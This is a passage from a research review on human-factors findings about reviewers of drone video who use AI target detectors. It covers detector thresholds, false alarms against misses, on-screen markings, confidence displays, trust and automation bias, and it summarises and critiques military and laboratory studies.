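| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Video targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Much of this fits Meyer's account. Busy pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm if their alert was prone to false alarms, compared with four seconds if it was prone to misses. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert then spent about 7.5 seconds longer checking the gauges before responding than pilots with the perfect alert did. Pilots with the miss-prone alert watched the gauges more and tended to find fewer targets in the video, though the statistical evidence for fewer targets was too weak to be certain. However, pilots with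 the false-alarm-prone alert also looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect alert, even though theirs missed only one fault. The false alarms seem to have made them trust the alert less even when it was silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this spread more directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report whose experiment also appeared as a journal article in 2007. They gave 32 students a joystick task and a gauge that was hard to read. Faults occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One version of the alarm caught every fault but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. Another never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Both versions were right 60% of the time. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

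In the false-alarm group, silence always meant that nothing was wrong, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even before any alarm, their joystick control was clearly worse than that of students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Misses did not reduce compliance the way false alarms did. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect one, while the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds.

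The false-alarm group was also worse at telling faults from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 in the miss group and 3.03 for students without an alarm. Students accepted 35% of the false alarms but overlooked only 5% of the faults that the miss-prone alarm failed to catch. The 35% is more worrying for people reviewing flags. At that rate, reviewers using the lenient setting in the worked example would accept 70 harmless objects instead of 20.

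### Objections to a clean split

Dixon and colleagues offered other explanations for their result. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the miss group only eight, so the interruptions themselves may have worsened joystick control. People also notice a false alarm straight away but may not notice a miss, and a string of obvious errors could make the whole system seem unreliable. They also warned that an effect in only one direction couldn't rule out a single underlying process, such as general distrust.

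The design also makes the two errors unusually easy to separate, because each imperfect alarm made only one kind of mistake. A detector monitoring a road will make both. In the false-alarm group, silence was always correct but occurred in only eight trials, so the students had little experience of it.

False alarms were more harmful than misses in the drone and gauge experiments, but results from other tasks are mixed. Schuler reports that Gérard and Manzey found people in a simulated chemical plant adjusted their behaviour more to misses than to false alarms. In experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots did better with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each.

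Schuler's work partly supports the split. When he combined results from many studies, people complied more as the share of correct alarms rose, and relied more as the share of correct silences rose. In his laboratory experiment, 125 people did a tracking task while deciding whether images contained a threat. They used feedback from each trial to adjust to the two shares separately. Reviewers of drone video often get no such feedback. If a reviewer rejects a flag on an armed truck and the truck drives away, nobody may find out that the flag was right.

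The combined studies also show that people can check an alarm instead of simply accepting or ignoring it, and that they check more often when the system is less reliable. Being able to check can reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start ignoring alarms after too many false ones. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in another simulated chemical plant. When most alarms were false, people who couldn't check them ignored many. Once they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But they started ignoring alarms again when the researchers made the other task harder.

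Reviewers can always check a flag against the video, so a lenient threshold may do little harm to compliance when the pace is slow. When they are busy, the same threshold could lead them to skip flags, including correct ones, or to accept them without checking properly. The number of false flags they can tolerate therefore depends on how much time they have for each flag.

Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested an aid that detected military targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone, a setting closer to this report's subject than gauges or chemical plants. Dixon and colleagues, summarising an earlier report of this work, wrote that false alarms disrupted the operator's other task at least as much as misses did. This again goes against the idea that only misses draw attention away from other work.

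*Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification* (Rogers and Khasawneh, 2019), a preliminary study, shows the effects of misses more clearly. Thirty students searched for red dots in video from simulated drones, with an aid that detected either 90% or 50% of them. In the reported results, which cover missions with four drones, students with the poorer aid spent longer looking at the video themselves, tagged targets less well and felt more frustrated. No other workload measure differed significantly. If a strict threshold makes the detector miss many targets, reviewers who know this may go back to doing much of the searching it was meant to spare them.

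### The 70% rule

According to the best-known guideline in this field, an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than none. Schuler traces it to a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who used 35 results from 20 studies to compare people's performance with and without an aid. They fitted a line relating the benefit of the aid to its reliability, and on that line aids went from harmful to helpful at about 70%. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, and the rest came from other differences between the studies.

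When targets are rare, 70% accuracy across all decisions is an almost meaningless threshold. In the worked example, the lenient setting classifies about 98.0% of the 10,000 objects correctly, and the strict setting about 99.8%. A detector that never raised a flag would find no targets, yet it would also be correct for about 99.8% of the objects, beating the strict setting by a few. All three easily pass the 70% test. The rule makes more sense when half the trials contain a target, as in the laboratory experiment with the joystick and gauge.

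In his dissertation, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) examined whether the figure held for finding vehicles on a battlefield and found no consistent threshold. The reliability an aid needed depended on whether it made false alarms or misses, how far away the vehicles were, and whether people had to find a vehicle or identify its type. It also depended on the measure of performance, so an aid could help by one measure and do harm by another.

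In the 2018 paper, Monfort and colleagues asked 140 students and paid online workers to click on tanks in still pictures of grassland. An aid placed tank icons above objects, and its reliability ranged from 25% to 100%. The aid's only errors were leaving tanks unmarked for one group and placing icons above houses for the other. Everyone also searched some pictures without the aid for comparison.

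When icons were missing, people spent longer on each picture and made up for the aid's failures, so they never missed more tanks than they did unaided. With false icons, even a small drop in reliability made people miss more tanks than they did unaided, although every tank had an icon. Overall, people in the false-alarm group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those in the missing-icon group, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. As the number of false icons grew, people in the false-alarm group spent less time searching and accepted more of the false icons. Monfort and colleagues suspected that these people were overwhelmed and gave up.

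This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, and it may be worse for targeting. A reviewer who ignores flags misses some real targets, but one who clicks through them carelessly also confirms houses as tanks. Soldiers would have much more reason to persist than participants who received $3 or course credit for a half-hour experiment, but the researchers doubted that motivation could sustain careful checking over long periods.

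Another weakness of the comparison is that the groups had different numbers of tanks to find in the 25% condition. The miss group had 36, nine of them marked, while the false-alarm group had only nine, along with 27 marked houses. People often miss more targets when targets are scarce, so the smaller number of tanks may explain some of the extra misses. The fourfold difference therefore probably shouldn't be used for planning.

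"Reliability" also meant something different in each group. For the miss group it was the hit rate, the share of tanks that had icons. For the false-alarm group it was the positive predictive value, the share of icons that were above tanks. The lenient detector in the worked example is 95% reliable by the first measure and less than 9% reliable by the second. A manufacturer could quote either figure honestly, so a buyer needs to ask for both, along with the base rate in the test footage.

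The two groups gave similar ratings for trust and workload, although their performance differed greatly. Asking reviewers which threshold they prefer, or how hard they find the work, could therefore fail to reveal how much false flags reduce their accuracy.

### Telling reviewers about the setting

If people don't notice how a threshold affects them, the obvious remedy is to tell them. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this with sonar images of the seafloor. Naval mine hunters face much the same problem as drone analysts. They have more images than they can easily search, and many harmless objects look like mines. Their detection software also tends to have a lenient threshold, because missing a mine is so dangerous.

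The 70 participants, recruited from a university, had no experience of the task. They decided whether each image contained a mine, and half of the images did. In two blocks of 100 images, the software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. At the lower false-alarm setting, it wrongly marked 6 of the 50 images without a mine and missed 11 of the 50 mines. At the higher setting, it wrongly marked 12 and missed 5. At both settings it classified about 83% of the images correctly, with a d′ of about 2, so the settings differed only in their threshold. Half of the participants were told which setting they had and its false-alarm rate.

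Participants who weren't told the setting became more willing to report a mine when the software drew more rectangles, although the number of mines hadn't changed. Those who were told answered in much the same way at both settings and trusted the software more. The false-alarm rate had no significant effect on trust in either group, although the paper states at one point in its conclusion that false alarms reduced trust.

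Knowing the rate did not make people significantly better at finding mines, and having the software apparently didn't either. Participants were right 84% of the time in their second block without the software, 81% with it at the lower false-alarm setting and 82% with it at the higher one. They were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects at the higher setting than in the second unaided block. The first unaided block, at 70%, isn't a fair comparison because participants were still improving at the start of the experiment.

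People and software together should have done better than this. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much better. If a person and the software each have a d′ of about 2 and make independent errors, combining their evidence perfectly would give a d′ of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. With mines in half the images, that would mean about 92% correct answers. Real errors overlap, since an object that the software misclassifies may mislead a person too, and nobody combines evidence perfectly, so the real gain would be smaller. But the participants gained nothing from software that was about as accurate as they were. Knocton and colleagues suggest that at the higher setting, people may have relied on the software instead of examining the images properly.

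Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to drone video. First, 39 of 45 rectangles (87%) were correct at the lower setting, and 45 of 57 (79%) at the higher one. These rates are far above the 9% and 44% in the worked example, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if nine flags in ten were wrong. Second, the participants were novices, and the researchers point out that trained operators might spot false alarms more easily.

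The briefing misstated the false-alarm rates, a mistake others could easily repeat. It told participants to expect a false alarm on 12% or 24% "of the trials", but those rates applied only to images without a mine, so the actual figures were 6% and 12% of all trials. If even the experimenters confused the two, a reviewer told of a "2% false-alarm rate" might well conclude that 98% of flags are correct. Knocton and colleagues recommend that future experiments tell people the positive predictive value instead. For the lenient setting, reviewers would be told to expect about one in eleven or twelve flags to be correct.

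Schuler found that people who received likelihood information adjusted slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience. The benefit may have been small because his participants got feedback after every trial and could learn the odds themselves. Reviewers who rarely find out whether they were right would have more to gain, but only if the likelihood they are given is correct for the footage they are watching. A likelihood based on last month's desert patrols, for example, could mislead someone watching a town.

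### Who should set the threshold

Some military sensors under development let users adjust the threshold. Monfort and colleagues expected soldiers to choose a lenient setting, which raises more flags, because overlooking a threat can get people killed while checking another flag seems only annoying. Their results suggest that such a setting could instead lead soldiers to miss more real threats. They recommended limiting how far users can adjust the threshold, providing training, or both.

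A single threshold for the whole picture may also be a poor choice. In the tank experiment, false icons did more harm when the objects were far away, because people found it harder to see that an icon was wrong. Monfort and colleagues suggested that designers could have a detector that is unreliable at long range mark only closer objects and leave people to search the distance. For a drone, this would mean a stricter threshold for objects that are only a few pixels across. Reviewers most want help with these objects, but are also least able to correct the detector's mistakes on them.

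The right threshold also depends on what happens to unflagged video. Paul's idea of using a weak detector to filter out irrelevant imagery needs a lenient setting, because reviewers will never see a target in the discarded footage. If reviewers watch all of the video, a stricter setting does less harm, because they may still find targets the detector missed.

To choose a setting, a unit's staff would need the hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, measured on footage like their own, and an estimate of how rare targets are there. They would then need to observe how their reviewers respond to flags at each threshold. The worked example's ratio of six wrong confirmations per extra target holds only if reviewers accept 10% of false flags at both settings. If they accepted 35% at the lenient setting and still 10% at the strict one, the lenient setting would add about 68 wrong confirmations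 for the same three extra targets, or roughly 24 for each.

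## Marking flags on screen, and the targets left unmarked

The threshold determines which objects get a mark, and a designer chooses how the mark looks. It can be a bright outline or a faint glow, with or without a confidence value. The design affects how fast a reviewer finds a marked truck, and may also affect whether she notices an armed truck that the detector missed.

Most of the experiments described here used *head-mounted displays*, goggles that either add graphics to the wearer's view of the world (augmented reality) or replace it with a simulated scene (virtual reality). The US Army wants such displays for soldiers on foot, who work under very different conditions from an analyst at a desk.

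### How one box can hide another truck

Suppose the detector draws a box around the pickup by the farm building but not around a second truck, parked nearby with a machine gun under a tarpaulin. The box captures the reviewer's attention when it appears. In *Low-contrast Acuity Under Strong Luminance Dynamics*, Hung, Callahan-Flintoft and colleagues (2021) explain that marks that have high contrast or come and go suddenly can capture attention and leave less for the rest of the scene.

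The reviewer then scans less widely. She keeps looking at the boxed pickup to work out whether it is carrying a gun or a pipe, and at most glances at the other truck. Psychologists call this *attentional tunnelling*. Once she has confirmed the pickup, she may stop searching. Doctors run the same risk with software that marks possible tumours on scans. Gardony, Okano and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, cite medical studies in which conspicuous marks led people to stop searching too early, especially when the things they were looking for were rare, as armed trucks are.

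A simple model of search shows why stopping is so tempting. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), write the average time to find a target among similar objects as

search time = a + (n × T) ÷ 2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time needed to reject each one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, after checking half of the objects. Warden and colleagues estimated T at about 0.4 seconds in their experiment. With 48 objects, the checking takes nearly 10 seconds. An accurate mark cuts this to 0.4 seconds, because the searcher checks only the marked object.

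A box around a target saves time because the reviewer skips the other objects. Skipping them does no harm when there is exactly one target, as the model assumes. But a reviewer who doesn't know how many armed trucks are in the picture would have to check all 48 objects, which takes about 19 seconds, so a box around one truck would save her almost no time unless she stopped early and risked missing another.

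Warden and colleagues describe direct evidence of such misses from a 2001 experiment by Yeh and Wickens. Soldiers searched for enemies with a cue that was right 85% of the time and appeared either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a headset. The arrow helped soldiers more than the handheld cue when it was right, but hurt their search more when it pointed at something harmless. Cues in the headset also made soldiers worse at detecting important threats that had no cue.

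The effect isn't inevitable, since people in the tank experiment by Monfort and colleagues made up for missing icons by searching longer. But up to three-quarters of the tanks had no icon, so participants had much more reason to keep looking than a reviewer whose detector seldom misses a target.

### Bright boxes and soft highlights

If a bright box attracts too much attention, a fainter mark might leave more for everything else. In *Augmented Target Recognition Display Recommendations* (2020), published in the journal of DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, Larkin, Geuss and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory recommended a soft highlight, which makes the target appear to glow, without a hard edge. Their main evidence was work by Kneusel and Mozer, who found that people searched still images better with soft highlights than with hard outlines.

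Gardony and colleagues tested both kinds of mark in a moving scene. Forty male soldiers guarded a checkpoint in virtual reality. In each trial, a figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier among civilians. He had to judge from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, then either shoot or let it pass. He also had to report a civilian who appeared in one of four windows, two of them well to the side. Each soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no marks. To imitate an imperfect detector, the software also marked three or four of the civilians in view.

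Neither the box nor the soft highlight reduced friend-or-foe errors or helped soldiers spot the approaching figure sooner. With the box, soldiers let the figure come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres on average, compared with 27.7 metres without marks and 27.3 with the soft highlight. They reported 87.5% of the people in the windows, and the marks made no clear overall difference to this rate. The only sign of tunnelling was that, with the soft highlight, soldiers reported 90% of the people who appeared at a preset time but 81% of those the software introduced while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. This could mean that the highlight narrowed their attention, the opposite of what its supporters hope for, although Gardony and colleagues call the finding tentative.

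Soldiers also found the glow more frustrating, rating their frustration at about 45 out of 100, compared with 36 without marks and 38 with the box. Some complained of eye discomfort. The researchers had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of real headsets, and they suspected that this made it flicker. An ordinary monitor doesn't need the grain, so the complaints are weaker evidence against soft highlights in general than against this version.

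The experiment was also a weak test of tunnelling. The approaching figure could emerge from only four places, and soldiers typically spotted it in under a second even without a mark, so a mark could improve little. They knew that someone would probably appear in a window, because someone did in 80% of trials. The person in the window also kept moving slightly, and soldiers reported 72% of the people they never looked at directly. A parked truck a few pixels wide would be much harder to notice from the corner of the eye.

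The Army has a second reason to want faint marks. Today's augmented-reality goggles make marks by adding light to the scene, so the marks vanish in bright sunshine. Hung and colleagues proposed darkening the target slightly instead. They worried that people couldn't see such a faint mark just after looking at something much brighter, so they had 15 people read dark letters that appeared a tenth of a second after a bright flash.

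When the letters were 20% darker than the background, the flash made no significant difference. In the hardest condition, the letters were only 10% darker and the flash was 100 times brighter than the background. The smallest detail people could make out then grew from 3.7 to 5.9 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), so they needed letters about 59% larger. The participants weren't searching for anything, and Hung and colleagues say the result may not hold for search in a natural scene.

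The publicity for the experiment went beyond what was tested. The Army Research Laboratory's *Researchers help Soldiers find targets with augmented reality* (2021) describes a soldier whose goggles highlight one target faintly enough that he also sees a second one, which a drone had missed. A picture shows the same scene with a strong highlight, and its caption says the highlight would keep the viewer from seeing the second soldier. The picture illustrates the hypothesis, not a finding. Hung and colleagues showed that people can see faint marks, but did not test whether faint marks help them find unmarked targets.

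For now, a thin box that leaves the object uncovered seems the safer choice for an analyst's screen. Soldiers in the checkpoint experiment decided slightly later with the box, when the figure was two or three metres closer, but they didn't make more errors or miss more people in the windows. They also found the box less irritating than the glow, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Soft highlights have better support in still images, so they are worth testing again on video without the flicker.

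### Yes-or-no labels and confidence values

An ordinary box marks a truck that barely passes the threshold the same way as one detected with near certainty, and it leaves a truck just below the threshold unmarked, like an empty field. Larkin and colleagues wanted a continuous scale, on which an object glows more strongly as the estimated threat rises, so that doubtful objects would get a faint mark instead of none. Their article and the checkpoint study both cite medical research in support of graded marks. In one such experiment, by Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe, showing the software's confidence reduced attentional tunnelling.

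Designers disagree about where to put the confidence value. Larkin and colleagues would build it into the highlight, because a separate percentage is one more thing to read and remember. After the trouble with the glow, Gardony and colleagues preferred to put it next to an ordinary box. People can misread it either way. Larkin and colleagues cite the widening cone on hurricane maps, which shows growing uncertainty about the storm's path but is often mistaken for growing danger. A highlight that brightens with certainty could cause a similar mistake by making a certainly harmless truck more conspicuous than a possibly armed one.

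Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, added a threat estimate to the checkpoint task. The analysis covers 29 of the 36 soldiers who took part. In one block of trials, they saw only a box. In another, a bar above the box filled up as the estimated threat rose from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". In a third, a row of ten dots filled up instead, because people often understand "eight out of ten" better than "80%". The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. The researchers expected the estimate to improve decisions and the dots to work best.

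There was little evidence that either display changed the overall number of errors, but the displays seemed to change the kind of errors soldiers made when the camouflage was clear and the figure started far away. With only the box, soldiers were cautious about calling someone an enemy. About 18% of their "enemy" decisions were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" ones. With the dots, the error rates were 33% and 37%, so the caution had almost disappeared. It also disappeared with the bar, but that result is less reliable because the published table gives an estimate for the bar that lies outside its own margin of error.

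Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they couldn't see the target well. If so, the soldiers trusted it at a bad time, because the estimate was least accurate while the figure was far away and they took only 3.3 seconds on average to decide. The margins of error are wide, though, and the paper reports no direct test of whether wrong "enemy" decisions were more common with the dots than with the box alone. Still, a confidence value could do harm without changing the total number of errors if more of those errors involve shooting a friend.

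An analyst has more time than a soldier at a checkpoint to use a confidence value, and could review the doubtful flags first. But a detector's raw score isn't necessarily a probability. Before displaying "80%", a unit's staff would have to confirm, on footage like their own, that about eight in ten flags with that value are correct.

### Showing where to look or what to look for

A mark can also help by describing the target instead of locating it. Warden and colleagues compared both kinds of mark with 56 students, who wore augmented-reality goggles in a room with 48 objects made of coloured toy blocks. The students studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then searched for it. In some trials an arrow pointed to the object, in others a small map showed its position, and in others the picture stayed in view throughout the search. Other trials had no cue.

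The cues were always right for half of the students and failed in 17% of trials for the other half. In those trials, the object they had studied was missing from the room, and the arrow or map led them to a lookalike. The correct response was to report that the object wasn't there. The experiment therefore measured whether people followed a wrong mark, not whether they missed an unmarked target.

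When it was right, the arrow saved people about 10 seconds compared with searching unaided, while the picture slowed them down. Accuracy with a correct cue was 89% for the arrow and 80% for the picture. When the cue was wrong, accuracy fell to 13% with the arrow and about as low with the map, but only to 43% with the picture (one sentence in the paper gives 57%). People took longer when the arrow was wrong, so some probably had doubts, but most still chose the lookalike.

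Warden and colleagues explain that the picture let people compare the object in front of them with an image instead of a fading memory. But the comparison between the picture and the arrow wasn't quite fair. In the failed trials, the arrow pointed at the wrong object, while the picture still showed the object that people had studied and was "wrong" only because nothing in the room matched it. The percentages are also imprecise because each student had only two failed trials with each kind of cue.

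When 17% of cues are wrong, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 76% with the arrow and about 74% with the picture. If people kept responding in the same way, the picture would give better accuracy once about 23% of cues were wrong. Both settings in the earlier threshold example produce a far higher share of wrong flags, but people would probably trust an arrow less if it failed that often.

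On a video screen, the box serves the same purpose as the arrow, and a designer could put a reference picture next to it. The students never had the arrow and the picture together, so the benefit of combining them is a guess. It would probably help most when the reviewer is looking for one particular truck, because someone looking for any truck with a machine gun already knows roughly what to look for.

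### Marks that land beside the target

A detector can recognise the right object and still mark the wrong place, for instance because of an error in the camera's position. Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, measured how much such misplacement matters. Of the setups described here, theirs is the closest to an analyst's workplace, because participants watched a simulated infrared feed on a desktop monitor, although they also steered the camera.

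Thirty soldiers took part, and the analysis covers 29. In each of 150 trials, they had up to 60 seconds to find the one person holding a rifle in a row of people. The researchers varied the distance, the spacing between people and the position of the mark. The mark was on target, off by 1, 3 or 5 degrees, or absent.

| Mark | Targets found, all distances | Targets found, longest distance | Time saved, longest distance |
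|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 70.6% | – |
| Exact | 99.7% | 99.3% | 21.2 s |
| Off by 1° | 99.5% | 98.6% | 18.1 s |
| Off by 3° | 98.0% | 94.9% | 13.4 s |
| Off by 5° | 97.9% | 94.5% | 12.9 s |

Even a mark 5 degrees off was much better than none. The zoomed picture was only 2.7 degrees wide, so a soldier who zoomed in on such a mark wouldn't have seen the target and would have had to look to either side. Exact marks and those 1 degree off saved more time when people stood closer together, but the less accurate marks didn't reliably do so.

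These soldiers searched around the mark, which students following a wrong arrow mostly failed to do. Both groups had been told that their cues wouldn't always work perfectly. The soldiers probably did better because they could see that the person under a misplaced mark had no rifle, while the students' arrow pointed to an object chosen to look like the target. The soldiers also had exactly one target to find in each scene, and whenever there was a mark, the target was near it. The experiment therefore didn't test whether they would notice a second, unmarked rifleman standing somewhere else. In traffic, a box that lags behind an armed truck might land on a similar truck behind it, and that error would be much harder to notice.

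### From goggles to an analyst's screen

Some of the headset results barely apply to desk work. The block objects were spread over 180 degrees and the goggles could show graphics across only 43, so an arrow saved people a lot of turning. But an analyst with one video feed can see the whole picture at once. Sunlight also isn't a problem indoors, which removes one of the two arguments for faint marks.

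Attentional tunnelling is more likely to carry over, because an analyst's box is drawn on the picture itself, much like a mark in goggles. Yeh and Wickens found tunnelling worse with a headset than with a handheld display, but the handheld display was separate from the scene, so this doesn't show that analysts are safer. Warden and colleagues also cite a review of aircraft displays that project information onto the pilot's forward view. Symbols that lined up with objects outside helped pilots, but made them worse at detecting events that the display didn't show. The medical studies also support this, since reading a scan is also a search for something rare in an image. Unlike a soldier at a checkpoint, an analyst can replay the video, but that won't help if she has already decided the search is over.

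Larkin and colleagues recommend including unmarked and wrongly marked targets in any test of a display. Tests need to count the unmarked ones separately. At the strict threshold in the earlier example, the detector flags 16 of 20 targets. Without any marks, reviewers might find 12 of those 16 and three of the other four. With bright boxes, they might find 15 of the 16 but only one of the other four. The total would rise from 15 to 16, so the boxes would look like an improvement, even though reviewers would miss three of the four targets that only a person could have found.

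## Accepting or rejecting a flag

When the reviewer sees the box around the pickup, she has to decide whether its label, "armed vehicle", is correct. She may accept the label without looking at the truck bed, or she may look, suspect that the gun is a pipe, and accept the label anyway. Both are automation bias, but they probably need different remedies. A reviewer who didn't look may need more time, while one who looked and still deferred to the label needs a reason to trust her own judgment.

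### Where trust comes from

A reviewer usually has some trust in a detector before she sees it work. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, describe trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They draw on a model by Hoff and Bashir, in which people start with some level of trust in a new machine and adjust it as they use it. Personality, experience with other software and colleagues' opinions affect the starting level. Trust should then rise when a flag proves right and fall when one proves wrong. Reviewers of drone video rarely learn whether a flag was right, so what they heard about the detector in training may shape their opinion of it for months.

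*Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), a master's thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that trust can change while the software's quality stays the same. It distinguishes three kinds of trust: rational trust, based on what the other party can do and how well they do it; affective trust, based on a belief that they mean well; and normative trust, based on a belief that failing would betray a duty. A soldier can trust a comrade in all three ways, but software has no goodwill or sense of duty, so only its performance is a sound reason to trust it.

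People often can't see that performance, and nobody can usefully follow a neural network's calculations as it works. Thompson suggests that they may then unknowingly answer an easier question, such as whether the software seems friendly. A human-like manner can make the software appear trustworthy or eerie without changing its accuracy. He wanted to disrupt an enemy's use of AI by making people distrust a working system or trust a damaged one. The thesis contains no experiment, but its argument is a good reason not to treat higher trust as a goal in itself.

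### Trust ratings and actual use

A questionnaire could identify the reviewers likely to accept too many flags if people acted on their stated trust in automation. Ranes and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared trust ratings with behaviour in 17 Army aviators. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four jobs at once, including tracking a target and monitoring a system for faults. They could hand any job to automation, either on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

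The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels. Those who generally trusted technology also rated their trust in this system higher, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. Workload better predicted whether they followed a prompt. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they did and 15.9 when they didn't. Since the prompts came when the aviators were already struggling, they may have accepted help because they needed it, whatever they thought of the system. Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores but not with lower workload ratings.

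Five minutes is very little time to learn whether a system is right 70% or 90% of the time, and 17 people are too few to show that reliability made no difference. Handing over a job also differs from judging a flag.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory was closer to a reviewer's work. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues tested 22 trained drone operators in the Army's simulator. For an hour, the operators searched a busy civilian area for an important target. They also tried out a system that alerted them to enemy armoured personnel carriers and gave their location. The operators had to check each alert and report whether a vehicle was there before the alert disappeared. The alerts were 90% correct for half of the operators and 70% correct for the other half.

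The researchers wanted a reliable way to raise and lower trust in later studies but didn't find one. The two groups gave similar answers on two standard trust questionnaires. On individual questions, operators with the better system said that it analysed problems more consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. But with so many questions, a few differences could easily arise by chance. Wilson and colleagues found that the gap in trust between the groups was widest among the most tired operators. That result rests on 22 people divided among six combinations of reliability and fatigue, an average of fewer than four in each.

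Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited fewer than the 34 operators they had planned for, and those who took part had already worked for 12 hours or more. The researchers had expected the groups to differ by a full standard deviation, but the difference was less than a fifth of that. The study shows that trained people can spend an hour checking alerts without forming clearly different opinions of a good system and a mediocre one. Given the small sample and long shifts, it doesn't show that operators ignore reliability. The researchers also recorded the operators' clicks on the alerts but report no results for them, so it is unknown whether the groups' behaviour differed more than their opinions.

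How much a reviewer says she trusts a system can differ from how much she uses it, for ordinary reasons. On a questionnaire she rates the system in general, but at work she decides about one truck at a time, with varying amounts of evidence and time. Her self-confidence also matters. An experiment by Chong and colleagues, which Horowitz and Kahn cite in a study described below, found that people with low self-confidence were more willing to rely on AI, even when it performed badly. Thompson adds that some organisations require people to use a system whether or not they trust it.

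### How a better detector can let more errors through

The review by Lyell and Coiera mentioned earlier found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems. A likely reason is that checking rarely pays off. If one flag in ten is wrong, a reviewer who checks them all soon catches a mistake. If one in a hundred is wrong, she may check all day and find almost nothing, and she gets little practice at recognising what a mistake looks like. What matters for the people in the trucks is

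wrong flags accepted = wrong flags raised × share of them that reviewers fail to catch

Suppose that out of 1,000 flags, 900 are correct, and reviewers catch 80 of the 100 wrong ones and accept the other 20. A better detector then raises 950 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, but the reviewers check less carefully and catch only half of the wrong ones. They now accept 25 wrong flags, so the result is worse even though the detector is better. If the detector improves until only ten flags are wrong, reviewers can accept at most ten wrong flags, even if they stop checking completely.

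A better detector is therefore dangerous mainly when reviewers' attention falls faster than the detector's errors. The numbers are invented, and a unit's staff would have to measure both attention and errors. The problem applies mostly to detectors whose flags are usually correct. Where targets are rare and the threshold is lenient, most flags are false, and reviewers have good reason to stay suspicious or give up.

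Kahn and colleagues conclude from the review that automation bias is mainly a matter of human factors and training. But when checks almost never find anything, checking less is partly a reasonable response, and training won't change how rarely checks find something.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested how often people follow wrong advice when they can see the right answer for themselves. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy. They were among 529 cadets invited from a compulsory international relations course and offered a few bonus points for taking part. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who did the same task in 2022. All 702 had attended university and, like almost all of the cadets, were 25 or younger.

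Participants learned to judge an aircraft by its wing taper, wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without time pressure and learned after each whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten test pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. The first five were easier and showed enough of the aircraft to determine the answer. In the harder five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

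After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their mind. The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or still being tested and trained. The source, the description and whether the advice was correct were all random. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

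Kahn and colleagues sorted the results of the easier rounds with AI advice into four outcomes. Switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice counted as automation bias, and switching to a right one as correct use. Not switching counted as a correct rejection if the advice was wrong and as algorithm aversion if it was right.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
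| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias, share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Automation bias when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Answers changed after any advice, from the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Answers changed after any advice, from its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed after well-tested adviser, from its text | 8.5% | 11.7% |
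| Changed after adviser still in training, from its text | 4.6% | 11.4% |

When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about one time in twelve, less than half as often as the public, who followed it about one time in five or six. The 3.9% figure understates the risk because about half of the rounds it counts had correct advice, so this error could not occur in them.

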